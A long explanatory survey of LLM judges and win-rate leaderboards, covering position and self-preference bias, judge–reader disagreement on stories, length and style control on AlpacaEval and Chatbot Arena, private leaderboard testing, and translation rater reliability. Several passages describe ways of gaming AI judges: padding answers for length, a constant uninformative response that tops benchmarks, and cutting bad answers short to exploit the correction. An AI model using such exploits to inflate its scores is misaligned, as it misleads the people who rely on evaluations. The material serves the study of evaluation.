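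When Zarei and colleagues made judges choose between summaries of equal length, swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and prompt layout. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt, whether it came first or second. Zarei and colleagues think judges fall back on position when they can't find a difference in quality. Allowing ties and having the judge reflect on each criterion before deciding reduced order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%.

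Strong judges now show little average preference for the first or second answer, but newer models aren't always better. In Norman and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 0.2 percentage points away from choosing each position equally often, compared with 4.5 points for GPT-4o, 8.3 for the much newer GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. A judge can also reverse many verdicts when the answers are swapped and still have a low average preference, because the reversals cancel out. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B had almost no average preference for either position but kept its verdict after a swap only 68% of the time.

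### Self-preference

A judge might rate its own model's answers highly because they are good, or because it misses mistakes that it would also miss in another model's answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from another model.

Recent measurements of judges' bias towards their own or related models are modest and mixed. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges' verdicts on related models with those of human annotators and unrelated judges, and found that the judge favoured the related model by 5 to 11 points in nine of 12 pairings. Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own answers by about 3 points. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points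 relative to other judges, while a Qwen judge disfavoured its own by 2.8. Zarei and colleagues found no self-preference in the one judge that had also written summaries.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the influence of writing style by having ten models choose story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model chose 20 sentences, repeated this 30 times, and then scored its own and the other models' selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score. But this advantage was only 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With those two included, it was 0.18 points.

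Labels had a larger effect. Judges gave selections an average of about 4.9 when the prompt labeled them as the judge's own and 4.5 when it labeled them as another language model's, regardless of who had made them. Most evaluations hide authorship, so this can't explain the 5 to 11 points in Mikhailov and colleagues' data. A shared writing style might explain them, because Chae and colleagues' design excluded style and so their results don't rule it out.

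### Stories by reasoning models

None of these features alone explains the largest recent disagreement between a judge and readers. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares short stories by reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, with those by models without this training. It pairs GPT-5, at two levels of reasoning effort, with GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The three matchups used the same 20 premises, for a total of 60 pairs of roughly 500-word stories.

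Seven students of English or psychology read every pair without knowing which model wrote which story. They chose the better story overall and on each of five qualities: authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. The judge combined Llama and Qwen models that scored each story from 1 to 5 on the same qualities, and the story with the higher average won. The researchers had chosen the models and prompts to match human ratings of 97 older stories, and the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with those ratings.

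| Reasoning model vs. other model | Human votes for reasoning model | 95% interval | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) vs. GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43.4–77.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) vs. GPT-4o | 62.9% | 45.7–80.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 vs. DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27.4–57.5% | 95% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | | 98.3% |

One rater chose the reasoning model's story in 37% of pairs and another in 80%. Any two raters agreed on the better story only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choices. The judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs.

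Comparing 55.2% with 98.3% somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because 55.2% is a share of votes and 98.3% is a share of pairs. If 55% of all readers preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a large enough panel would choose it by majority every time. But this difference in measurement can't explain the DeepSeek results, where the raters leaned towards V3 and the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. In one of those pairs, all seven raters preferred V3's story but the judge chose R1's.

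The researchers tested several possible causes:

- **The way they combined the judges.** Each of the five combinations of model and prompt preferred the reasoning models' stories on its own, in 87% to 99% of comparisons that weren't ties. Three of the five used the same Llama model, so they are not fully independent.
- **Familiar text.** Judges might prefer text that they find predictable. But one of the judge models, Llama 3.1 70B, found the reasoning model's story less predictable in all 60 pairs.
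- **Sentence length.** GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average, and both the judge and the raters tended to prefer shorter sentences. But the sentences of the two DeepSeek models were about equally long.
- **Careless raters.** The raters' median times ranged from about two to seven minutes per pair, and leaving out any one of them changed the overall result by at most 4.1 points. For six of the seven, overall choices clearly followed their choices on at least one of the five qualities, which suggests that they cared about different things and weren't guessing.

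A preference for longer stories doesn't explain the results either, since GPT-5's stories were on average shorter than GPT-4o's and R1's were longer than V3's. The researchers did not measure narrative polish or how explicitly the stories state emotions, so the judge could have rewarded either.

The judge's earlier validation was also a poor test of its reliability on this task. The 97 older stories included work by Reddit users and by weak models from 2023, so they differed much more in quality than two stories by current models do. ROUGE scores likewise stopped matching the judgments of OpenAI's labelers once the summaries improved.

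### Human stories and AI stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories by Reddit users with 100 by five recent language models. Without knowing who had written them, 115 volunteers rated stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, and Llama 3.3 70B did the same. The table shows the average ratings for five of the qualities, with human-written stories first and AI stories second.

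| Quality | Human raters | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 → 3.27 | 4.90 → 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 → 3.54 | 4.86 → 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 → 3.63 | 4.43 → 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 → 3.18 | 4.20 → 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 → 3.07 | 4.77 → 4.90 |

The raters saw a statistically significant difference on only two of the 11 qualities, elaboration and authenticity, both in favour of the AI stories, while the judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11. On creativity, the judge's gap of 0.10 was no larger than the raters' 0.11, partly because scores can't go above 5. On novelty, the judge's gap was almost five times as large. Tutone and colleagues describe this as self-preference, but the judge was Llama, which wrote none of the stories, so it seems to give AI prose higher scores more generally.

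The judge gave all 100 AI stories a perfect score for creativity. A developer who generated 16 stories and used this judge to pick the most creative would probably find them all tied. Its scores for the human-written stories varied, but their correlation with the raters' scores was only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Seven other automatic metrics did no better. One was designed to measure creativity by how little of a text's wording already appears on the web, and its correlation with rated creativity was 0.07.

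These low correlations partly reflect noisy human data, because each story had only 2.2 ratings on average. Translation may also have narrowed the difference the raters saw, since most were native Italian speakers and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human-written stories into Italian.

### What written criteria leave out

Judges may also disagree with readers because nobody can fully write down what readers want. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of human preference this affects. They collected 2.8 million texts with real outcomes, such as which papers a conference accepted or how many votes a story received. For each of 42 tasks, they then built three models to predict the outcome:

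- The **verifiable** model uses only computer programs, which can check things like whether code passes its tests or how a story divides into paragraphs.
- The **articulable** model adds criteria written in words and scored by an LLM judge, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning".
- The **full** model is a language model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes, with the scores from the other criteria as extra input.

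What the full model predicts beyond the articulable one is an estimate of the preference that people share but that the written criteria miss. Spangher and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a successful text above an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of predictable preference that the written criteria and programs cover is

(AUC of articulable model − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5).

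For votes on Reddit stories, the two AUCs are 0.665 and 0.792, so the criteria cover 57%. In peer review, they cover 64% for paper prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. These two fields have the largest gaps of the seven in the study. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, the criteria cover about 85% or more on average. The gap also depends on who is choosing, since expert "best of" lists of stories showed no gap.

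When annotators examined texts that scored high under the full model but not under the written criteria, they often mentioned clear writing, a twist or a new idea. People can easily name these qualities, but it is hard to write a rule that a judge can use to decide when a twist works.

The full model could also be learning features unrelated to quality, such as which topics are popular. Spangher and colleagues searched for such features and estimated that removing them all would lower the full model's AUC for Reddit stories to about 0.73. The written criteria would then cover 72% instead of 57%. Votes and citations measure popularity as well as merit, so a gap in predicting them is not purely a gap in judging quality.

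### Could better rubrics close the gap?

Better instructions sometimes help LLM judges agree with people. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) had a judge compare each story with a reference story and analyse it before rating it. The judge then ranked 75% of story pairs the same way people did, an improvement of 15%.

In Soumik's tests on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, a five-part rubric changed LLM judges' agreement with people by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, which is within sampling error. Combining the rubric with step-by-step reasoning and judging each pair in both orders raised agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no measurable difference for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

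Mikhailov and colleagues found that asking judges about each criterion separately made almost no difference to their agreement with annotators on average, and lowered it when judges also had to explain their verdicts. When a verdict disagreed with the annotators', people who read only the judge's explanation could identify that verdict 87% of the time, so judges gave coherent reasons for choices that annotators rejected. Adding more judges didn't help, because they made many of the same mistakes. In 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges unanimously disagreed with the annotator. Some of these disagreements may be due to annotator mistakes, since only one annotator labelled each pair.

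Spangher and colleagues tested the limits of rubrics most directly. Increasing the number of criteria for Reddit stories from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that an unlimited search would reach only 0.668. Across all tasks, they estimate that perfect wording of the criteria would add at most 0.05 and an ideal judge at most 0.031. None of this brought the articulable model up to the full one. "Articulable" here means what current methods can put into words for current judges, so the limit could change.

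What the written criteria miss affects which outputs are chosen. Spangher and colleagues had the full model and the criteria-based model pick the best from groups of human-written texts where people had already made a choice. The full model matched people's choice more often, by 6 percentage points for Reddit stories, 11 for paper acceptance and 17 for citations. In groups that included AI-generated texts, the full model's top choice ranked at about the 70th percentile by the written criteria, while the criteria-based model's top choice ranked at only about the 60th percentile by the full model.

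For a prompt about a necromancer, a scene full of dialogue with rising stakes scored higher on the written criteria, while a quiet first-person account with a distinctive voice scored higher under the full model. Readers did not rate these stories, and Spangher and colleagues did not train a model on either score. But the comparison suggests that a developer who optimises for a rubric will get more of what the rubric describes and may lose some qualities that readers like but the rubric omits.

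## How have win-rate leaderboards dealt with the gap?

By early 2024, a developer could raise a model's rank on a popular leaderboard by making it write longer answers, because the LLM judge favoured length. Researchers responded by estimating how much length had added to each win rate and subtracting that amount. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by its visitors' votes, soon made the same kind of correction to its rankings.

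### A win rate against one baseline

MT-Bench, one of the first chatbot tests to use an LLM judge, has 80 questions. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared LLM judges with 58 experts and thousands of Arena visitors. Strong LLM judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts agreed with one another.

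AlpacaEval reports a win rate instead. For each of 805 fixed instructions, the model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both write an answer. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, sees the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. If pᵢ is this probability for instruction i, then

win rate = 100 × (p₁ + … + p₈₀₅) / 805.

The baseline scores 50% against itself.

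AlpacaEval's designers did not correct for length, because the people in their data also favoured longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows the leaderboard once developers were competing on it. In March 2024, GPT-4 Turbo ranked first, followed by three open models whose developers had used PairRM, a small reward model, to train them or to select their outputs. The table includes two of these three.

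| Model | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Win rate after length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Snorkel's tuned Mistral, best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Contextual's tuned Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |

The two Mistral models have only 7 billion parameters, yet they beat Claude 3 Opus on the original win rate, with answers almost twice as long. After length control, they trail it by about ten points. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias. The models' developers may not have intended this, since a reward model that favours long answers would have the same effect.

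### Setting the length difference to zero

Length control starts with a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's choice from three things. For model m on instruction x,

P(m wins) = logistic[θ + φ × tanh(Δ / σ) + ψ × γₓ],

where logistic(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). The terms are:

- **Model:** θ is the model's general strength compared with the baseline.
- **Length:** Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of this difference across instructions. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect.
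- **Instruction:** γₓ reflects how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how much this affects the comparison with model m.

Dubois and colleagues first fit these numbers to the judge's verdicts. They then set Δ to zero for every instruction, which removes the length term, and average the resulting probabilities. This average estimates the win rate the judge would have given if both answers had always been equally long.

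For example, suppose a model has θ = −0.60 and φ = 1.00. On two instructions, its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76. The instruction term is 0.40 for the first and −0.40 for the second.

| Instruction | Sum with length | Win probability | Sum without length | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.56 | 64% | −0.20 | 45% |
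| Second | −0.24 | 44% | −1.00 | 27% |
| Average | | 54% | | 36% |

The model appears to be slightly better than the baseline, but length control makes it clearly worse.

The regression can estimate φ because a model's answers are longer than the baseline's on some instructions and shorter on others. If a model almost always writes longer answers than the baseline, few examples have Δ near 0, and the corrected win rate is partly an extrapolation.

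Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's original win rate ranged from 22.9% with the concise prompt to 64.3% with the detailed one. Length control narrowed the range to 41.9%–51.6%. Some of the remaining gap may be a real difference in quality, since a very short answer can leave out things people want to know.

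Length control also brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. A typical model went from about four ranks away from its Arena position to about two. The evidence for this improvement is not conclusive (p = 0.07).

A developer can also exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers short. The model's losses then look like an effect of length, and the correction raises its win rate to compensate. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data clearly support a larger value. This reduced the manipulated win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

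### Style control for human votes

In August 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators introduced a similar correction, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. Their method adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

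Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, and the four z values compare their answers on length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total, so a 20-token difference gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. Each γ is the effect of one style feature on voters, and the regression estimates these effects and the models' strengths together.

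Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, which is a log-odds of 0.41. Both use the same formatting, but A writes 600 tokens and B writes 300, so z for length is 0.33. If γ for length is 1.5, length accounts for 0.50 of A's log-odds. Subtracting this leaves a log-odds of −0.09, so the model predicts that A would win only 48% of votes if their answers were the same length.

With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on hard prompts. Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features.

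AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, while Arena's formula uses the same length coefficient, γ, for all of them. On Arena, a model that writes long answers because it explains things well therefore loses as much credit for length as one that pads its answers.

### When length is part of quality

The obvious objection to both methods is that style can make an answer better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they only observed votes and can't separate the effect of length from the effects of other qualities that accompany it. Their example is a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and may also improve it. Arena later offered a correction for sentiment (how positive an answer sounds) and gave a similar warning.

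Setting the length difference to zero also overcorrects for the judges' bias, because people tend to choose longer answers too, though less strongly. A ranking that ignores length completely should therefore differ somewhat from human preferences.

Length control probably raised AlpacaEval's agreement with Chatbot Arena, which is fairly good evidence against the objection that it removes a real sign of quality. Agreement should have fallen if the judge's preference for length had mainly reflected quality that voters recognise. Dubois and colleagues also point out that length may predict preference well until developers start to optimise for it, so a correction can be useful even if long answers used to be better on average.

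Chatbot Arena's human votes can't settle the question, and neither can a judge trained to predict them, because those votes are what the operators are correcting. Li and colleagues proposed randomised trials that vary length and formatting, which would directly measure how these features affect voters. The trials still would not show whether voters are right to like a well-formatted answer. Style control is therefore best seen as a second ranking for people who care less about presentation.

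### What a high correlation proves

Developers of automatic benchmarks usually validate them by their agreement with Chatbot Arena. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) explains that Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from the site and has an LLM judge compare each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement between Arena-Hard's rankings and Chatbot Arena's, at a cost of $20 per model evaluated.

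However, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed that giving the same uninformative response to every prompt could get top results on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The benchmarks' high correlations were real, but they were measured on ordinary chatbots. As with translation metrics, they can't be used to predict how a judge will treat a system built to score well with it.

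A wide range of models also makes a high correlation easier to achieve. AlpacaEval's leaderboard included models with win rates of 2% as well as 50%, and almost any sensible judge would rank those correctly. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that automatic rankings became much less accurate when the models were close in quality. Developers face this problem when they choose between two versions of the same model or compare it with its nearest rival.

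Agreement with voters is also only one standard for judging a leaderboard. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

### People and judges on the same comparisons

A more direct test is to build one ranking from human votes and another from a judge's votes on the same pairs. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for data analysis. On its website, users upload a dataset and a question, and two AI agents each produce a full report with code, charts and conclusions. The user then picks the better report without knowing which model wrote it. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

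The researchers then gave 500 of the comparisons to three LLM judges. They fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to each judge's choices and compared it with the ranking from the human votes on the same pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with individual votes | Rank correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 |

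These correlations are far below the 0.98 reported for AlpacaEval, and noise probably explains part of the difference. Six of the 12 models were within 82 rating points of one another when all 2,038 votes were counted. With only a quarter of the votes, each of those six ratings would have a margin of error of about 70 points or more, so two groups of human voters might also rank them differently. Sun and colleagues collected only one vote per comparison, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

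But the judges and users differed in consistent ways. When one report had more figures, users chose it 69.7% of the time and the judges 56.7% on average. Users also chose the report with more pages 11 percentage points more often than the judges did. The judges leaned more towards reports whose agents had made more tool calls and generated more files, and their explanations emphasised validation and statistical support.

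In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The three judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, while users chose it in 41%. The users seem to have given more weight to presentation than the judges did, which is the reverse of what many people would expect from research on judges' biases. But the judges were likely to favour the report they had rated more correct, and 37 cases are too few to show that users preferred the less correct one.

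### Private testing on a human leaderboard

Developers can also optimize their models for human votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena using data on 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many unreleased models anonymously and published only the score of the one they chose to release. In the three months before Meta released Llama 4, it tested at least 27 variants on the main site, and Google tested 10. They found no such tests by academic labs.

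This amounts to best-of-n with human voters in place of a metric, so the winning variant's score is too high on average. In Singh and colleagues' simulations, testing 10 or 20 variants raised the best score by 50 to 100 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed these figures, pointing out that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

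Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer who keeps only the best score benefits from that noise. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies, tested this briefly, would score about 20 points too high on average. This is less than the simulations suggested but enough to gain several places.

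The larger disagreement is about variants that really differ. Two versions of Aya Vision 32B, each better on some benchmarks, scored 1,059 and 1,097. Fresh votes would not remove a gain from picking the version voters prefer. LMArena sees this selection as a benefit because the site helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues see a risk that developers will fit their models to Arena's voters without making them better in general.

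A leaderboard can rank a different model from the one available to users, as happened with Llama 4. LMArena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly available version as a separate entry and changed its rules.

#### Who gets the data

Companies also receive useful data when their models appear on the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena counts open models' appearances differently and puts their share at 40.9%.

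To test how much such data help, the researchers fine-tuned a model on different mixtures, keeping the total amount of training fixed. As the share of Arena data rose from 0 to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would see the same gain. The objection is fair, and this is another large improvement in a judge's win rate that human raters haven't confirmed.

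Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the score of every model tested and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena did not accept either proposal. It said that any developer could test several variants if it had the capacity to run them, and that it publishes results only for models available to the public. But it promised that after heavy private testing, it would label scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

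### Leaderboards in late 2026

Chatbot Arena began as an academic project and is now run by a company called Arena. The company's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) and *Product Changelog* (2026) record the main corrections since the dispute.

| Date | Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Search leaderboard returns to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default | Style affects votes differently in search |
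| September 2025 | Filter for voters with unusual patterns | Arbitrary votes |
| September 2025 | "Preliminary" label for models tested before release | Inflated scores from private testing |
| May 2026 | Correction for position, for comparisons started within an ordinary chat | Voters favour the answer on the left |
| May 2026 | Correction for shared developer, for the same comparisons | Voters favour a model from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies |
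| July 2026 | Optional factuality ranking | Voters may like answers that contain false claims |
| July 2026 | AutoEval scores | New models have too few votes |

Arena also shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, which makes it harder to treat a lead of a few points as a win.

Arena's factuality ranking combines votes with checks of individual claims. Arena has labelled more than 2 million claims from real conversations and gives factuality a default weight of 25%, so a model that voters like but that often gets facts wrong can't reach the top. The weight is a judgment about how much accuracy should matter relative to other things people want. Users have to switch this ranking on, at least in the version introduced in July.

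AutoEval adds an automatic metric to the human leaderboard. A reward model trained on millions of past votes compares a new model's answers with those of existing models, and the site shows the resulting score, clearly labelled, until enough people have voted. Arena trained a version on votes up to April 2026 and tested it on models released later. The rank correlation with live votes was above 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time.

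This is better evidence than a correlation on old models, but it still comes from models that nobody had selected using AutoEval. Arena suggests that developers use AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool. The shortlisted models' AutoEval scores will tend to be too high. The live votes that follow can check those scores, as long as developers don't treat the first-day score as final.

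Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard based on user preferences, with its own style control. Arena-Hard now uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to LLM Stats' *Arena Hard*, which lists results for 26 models. Researchers, including Soumik, still use MT-Bench's human votes to test judges.

Arena has partly moved away from votes when evaluating agents that carry out long tasks. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models by what happens during real sessions, such as how often users have to correct them or whether commands fail. These measures also need corrections. One score measured how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, so a model whose commands never failed got no credit. In October, Arena replaced that score with the number of failures per command and began detecting failures with an LLM judge instead of fixed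 rules.

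## Could the metric be right and the raters wrong?

Human raters also make mistakes, especially when they lack the expertise or time to find errors. A small study can miss a real difference between two systems. A metric-trained model could therefore be better than an expert pipeline even when raters see no difference or prefer the pipeline.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

The best-known evidence that metrics can outdo raters comes from Freitag and colleagues, who compared professional translators' error marking with WMT's own ratings from 2020. WMT's raters were researchers and translators for English into German, and crowd workers for Chinese into English. The crowd workers compared each output with a human translation rather than the Chinese source.

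The table shows how often the WMT raters' ranking and the average metric's ranking each put a pair of machine systems in the same order as the professionals did. The percentages follow from the paper's published scores and correlations. Guessing would give 50%.

| Language pair | WMT's raters | Average metric |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 67% | 82% |
| Chinese–English | 64% | 72% |

With only seven and eight machine systems, these figures are rough, but almost every metric agreed with the professionals better than WMT's raters did.

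The scoring method doesn't fully explain the difference. When Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers and professionals use the same 0–6 scale for Chinese–English, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, while the crowd ranked them second and seventh. The crowd's scores were also noisier, because they came from one rating per segment rather than three. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easy to check. The human translation that WMT's raters ranked last in English–German was a paraphrase by linguists told to change as much of the wording as possible.

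The metrics ranked human translations poorly too. When Freitag and colleagues added these to the systems being ranked, the average metric's agreement with the professionals fell to 56% in English–German and 58% in Chinese–English. So the metrics beat WMT's raters at ranking machine systems but were little better than guessing once human translations were included. The systems also date from 2020, before developers commonly tuned translation models to learned metrics.

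WMT has since recruited more qualified raters, but some of their ratings are still doubtful. Kocmi and colleagues report that a researcher who re-annotated part of the 2025 Serbian data found that the official annotators had left some non-existent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. They had also penalised translations for using the Latin script instead of Cyrillic, giving them scores anywhere from 10 to 90. The researcher thought that two systems might be underrated for this reason, and that Claude and a commercial service might be overrated.

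Professional translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs that year. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that translation is hard even for professionals, and that the annotators' tastes in style and wording may also have played a part. If taste was the reason, the raters may have undervalued expert work. The researcher thought the professional Serbian translation might be underrated.

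### How low agreement limits a correlation

Kocmi and colleagues measured rater agreement by giving all annotators in a language pair the same set of translations and correlating their scores. The correlations ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic.

These figures limit how well any metric can appear to do. Suppose each rater's score for a text is its quality q plus a random error e, and that the errors of different raters are independent. The correlation between two raters is then

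r = Var(q) / [Var(q) + Var(e)].

If two raters' scores correlate at r, a metric that measured quality perfectly would correlate at √r with one rater's scores and at √[2r / (1 + r)] with the average of both raters' scores.

| English into | Rater agreement (r) | Highest possible correlation with one rater | With the average of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
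| Japanese | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Russian | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Icelandic | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Under these assumptions, a metric that correlates at 0.50 with a single Japanese rater is close to perfect, even though 0.50 looks mediocre. In Icelandic, the same correlation would indicate a real weakness in the metric. But the calculation counts anything the raters share as quality. If they all prefer literal translations, a metric without that bias will score below the limit even if it is right.

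Agreement also depends on how much the texts differ. Half of the Egyptian Arabic systems scored near zero, mostly for writing the wrong variety of Arabic, which three annotators could easily agree on. In Chinese, all 19 entries averaged between 70 and 89, so the annotators had to judge much smaller differences. The Arabic annotators' agreement of 0.96 therefore doesn't show that they were better at comparing two good translations.

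English–Czech and Czech–German have no agreement figure because a single person rated everything. A significance test on those ratings can show that this annotator consistently preferred one system, but not that other people would.

Low agreement on individual texts matters much less when scores are averaged over hundreds of texts. Zouhar and colleagues found an average gap of 20 points between annotators who saw one Japanese translation at a time. If the errors are normally distributed, that implies a random error of about 18 points per score. At WMT25, each Japanese system received about 378 scores, so the difference between two systems' averages would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. Shy-hunyuan-MT was 5.9 points behind Gemini in Japanese. Random error is therefore a poor explanation for its fall from first place, although a bias the raters shared could still be responsible.

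### Metrics that match a human rater

In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) included human annotators in the tests researchers use to compare metrics. The best metrics often ranked as high as the humans or higher. Proietti and colleagues still advise caution about claiming that metrics have reached human parity.

One reason for caution is that a metric can most easily match a human rater where human raters are least reliable. If two raters correlate with each other at r, and a metric correlates with true quality at ρ with errors independent of the raters', the formula for agreement gives a correlation of ρ√r between the metric and one rater. The metric therefore matches a second rater once ρ reaches √r, which is only 0.53 in Japanese but 0.83 in Icelandic.

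Tencent's error-listing judge, TransRubric, did well in a similar test. *Hy-MT3* reports that ten annotators with English degrees or majors each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each of 217 source texts. The researchers checked how often each rater agreed with a gold standard on which translation in a pair was better.

The gold score for each translation was the average of the ten annotators' scores after translation experts had revised them. *Hy-MT3* points out that this may favour the human annotators, since each of them contributed to the gold standard.

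TransRubric agreed with the gold standard on 59.9% of pairs, fourth among the 11 raters. The best annotator reached 61.3% and the average annotator 54.7%. With 651 pairs, each figure has a standard error of at least two points, so fourth place is hard to distinguish from first. TransRubric's lead over the average annotator is more convincing.

This is good evidence for using TransRubric instead of one such annotator, but not for trusting it over a panel, because the panel's revised average was the standard and TransRubric disagreed with it on four in ten pairs. Tencent also developed both TransRubric and the translation models it evaluates with TransRubric.

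*Hy-MT3* describes TransRubric as far more consistent than people, but it compares repeated scores from one judge with scores from ten different people. TransRubric's scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, compared with 15.6 points across the ten annotators. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, when the same annotator scored a translation twice, the two scores differed by about 10 points, half the difference between two annotators' scores. Consistency also doesn't make a judge accurate, since a judge that gave every translation 80 would be perfectly consistent.

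### Too few comparisons

A study may find no human preference simply because it is small. Suppose that readers would choose the metric-trained model's output in 55% of comparisons. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

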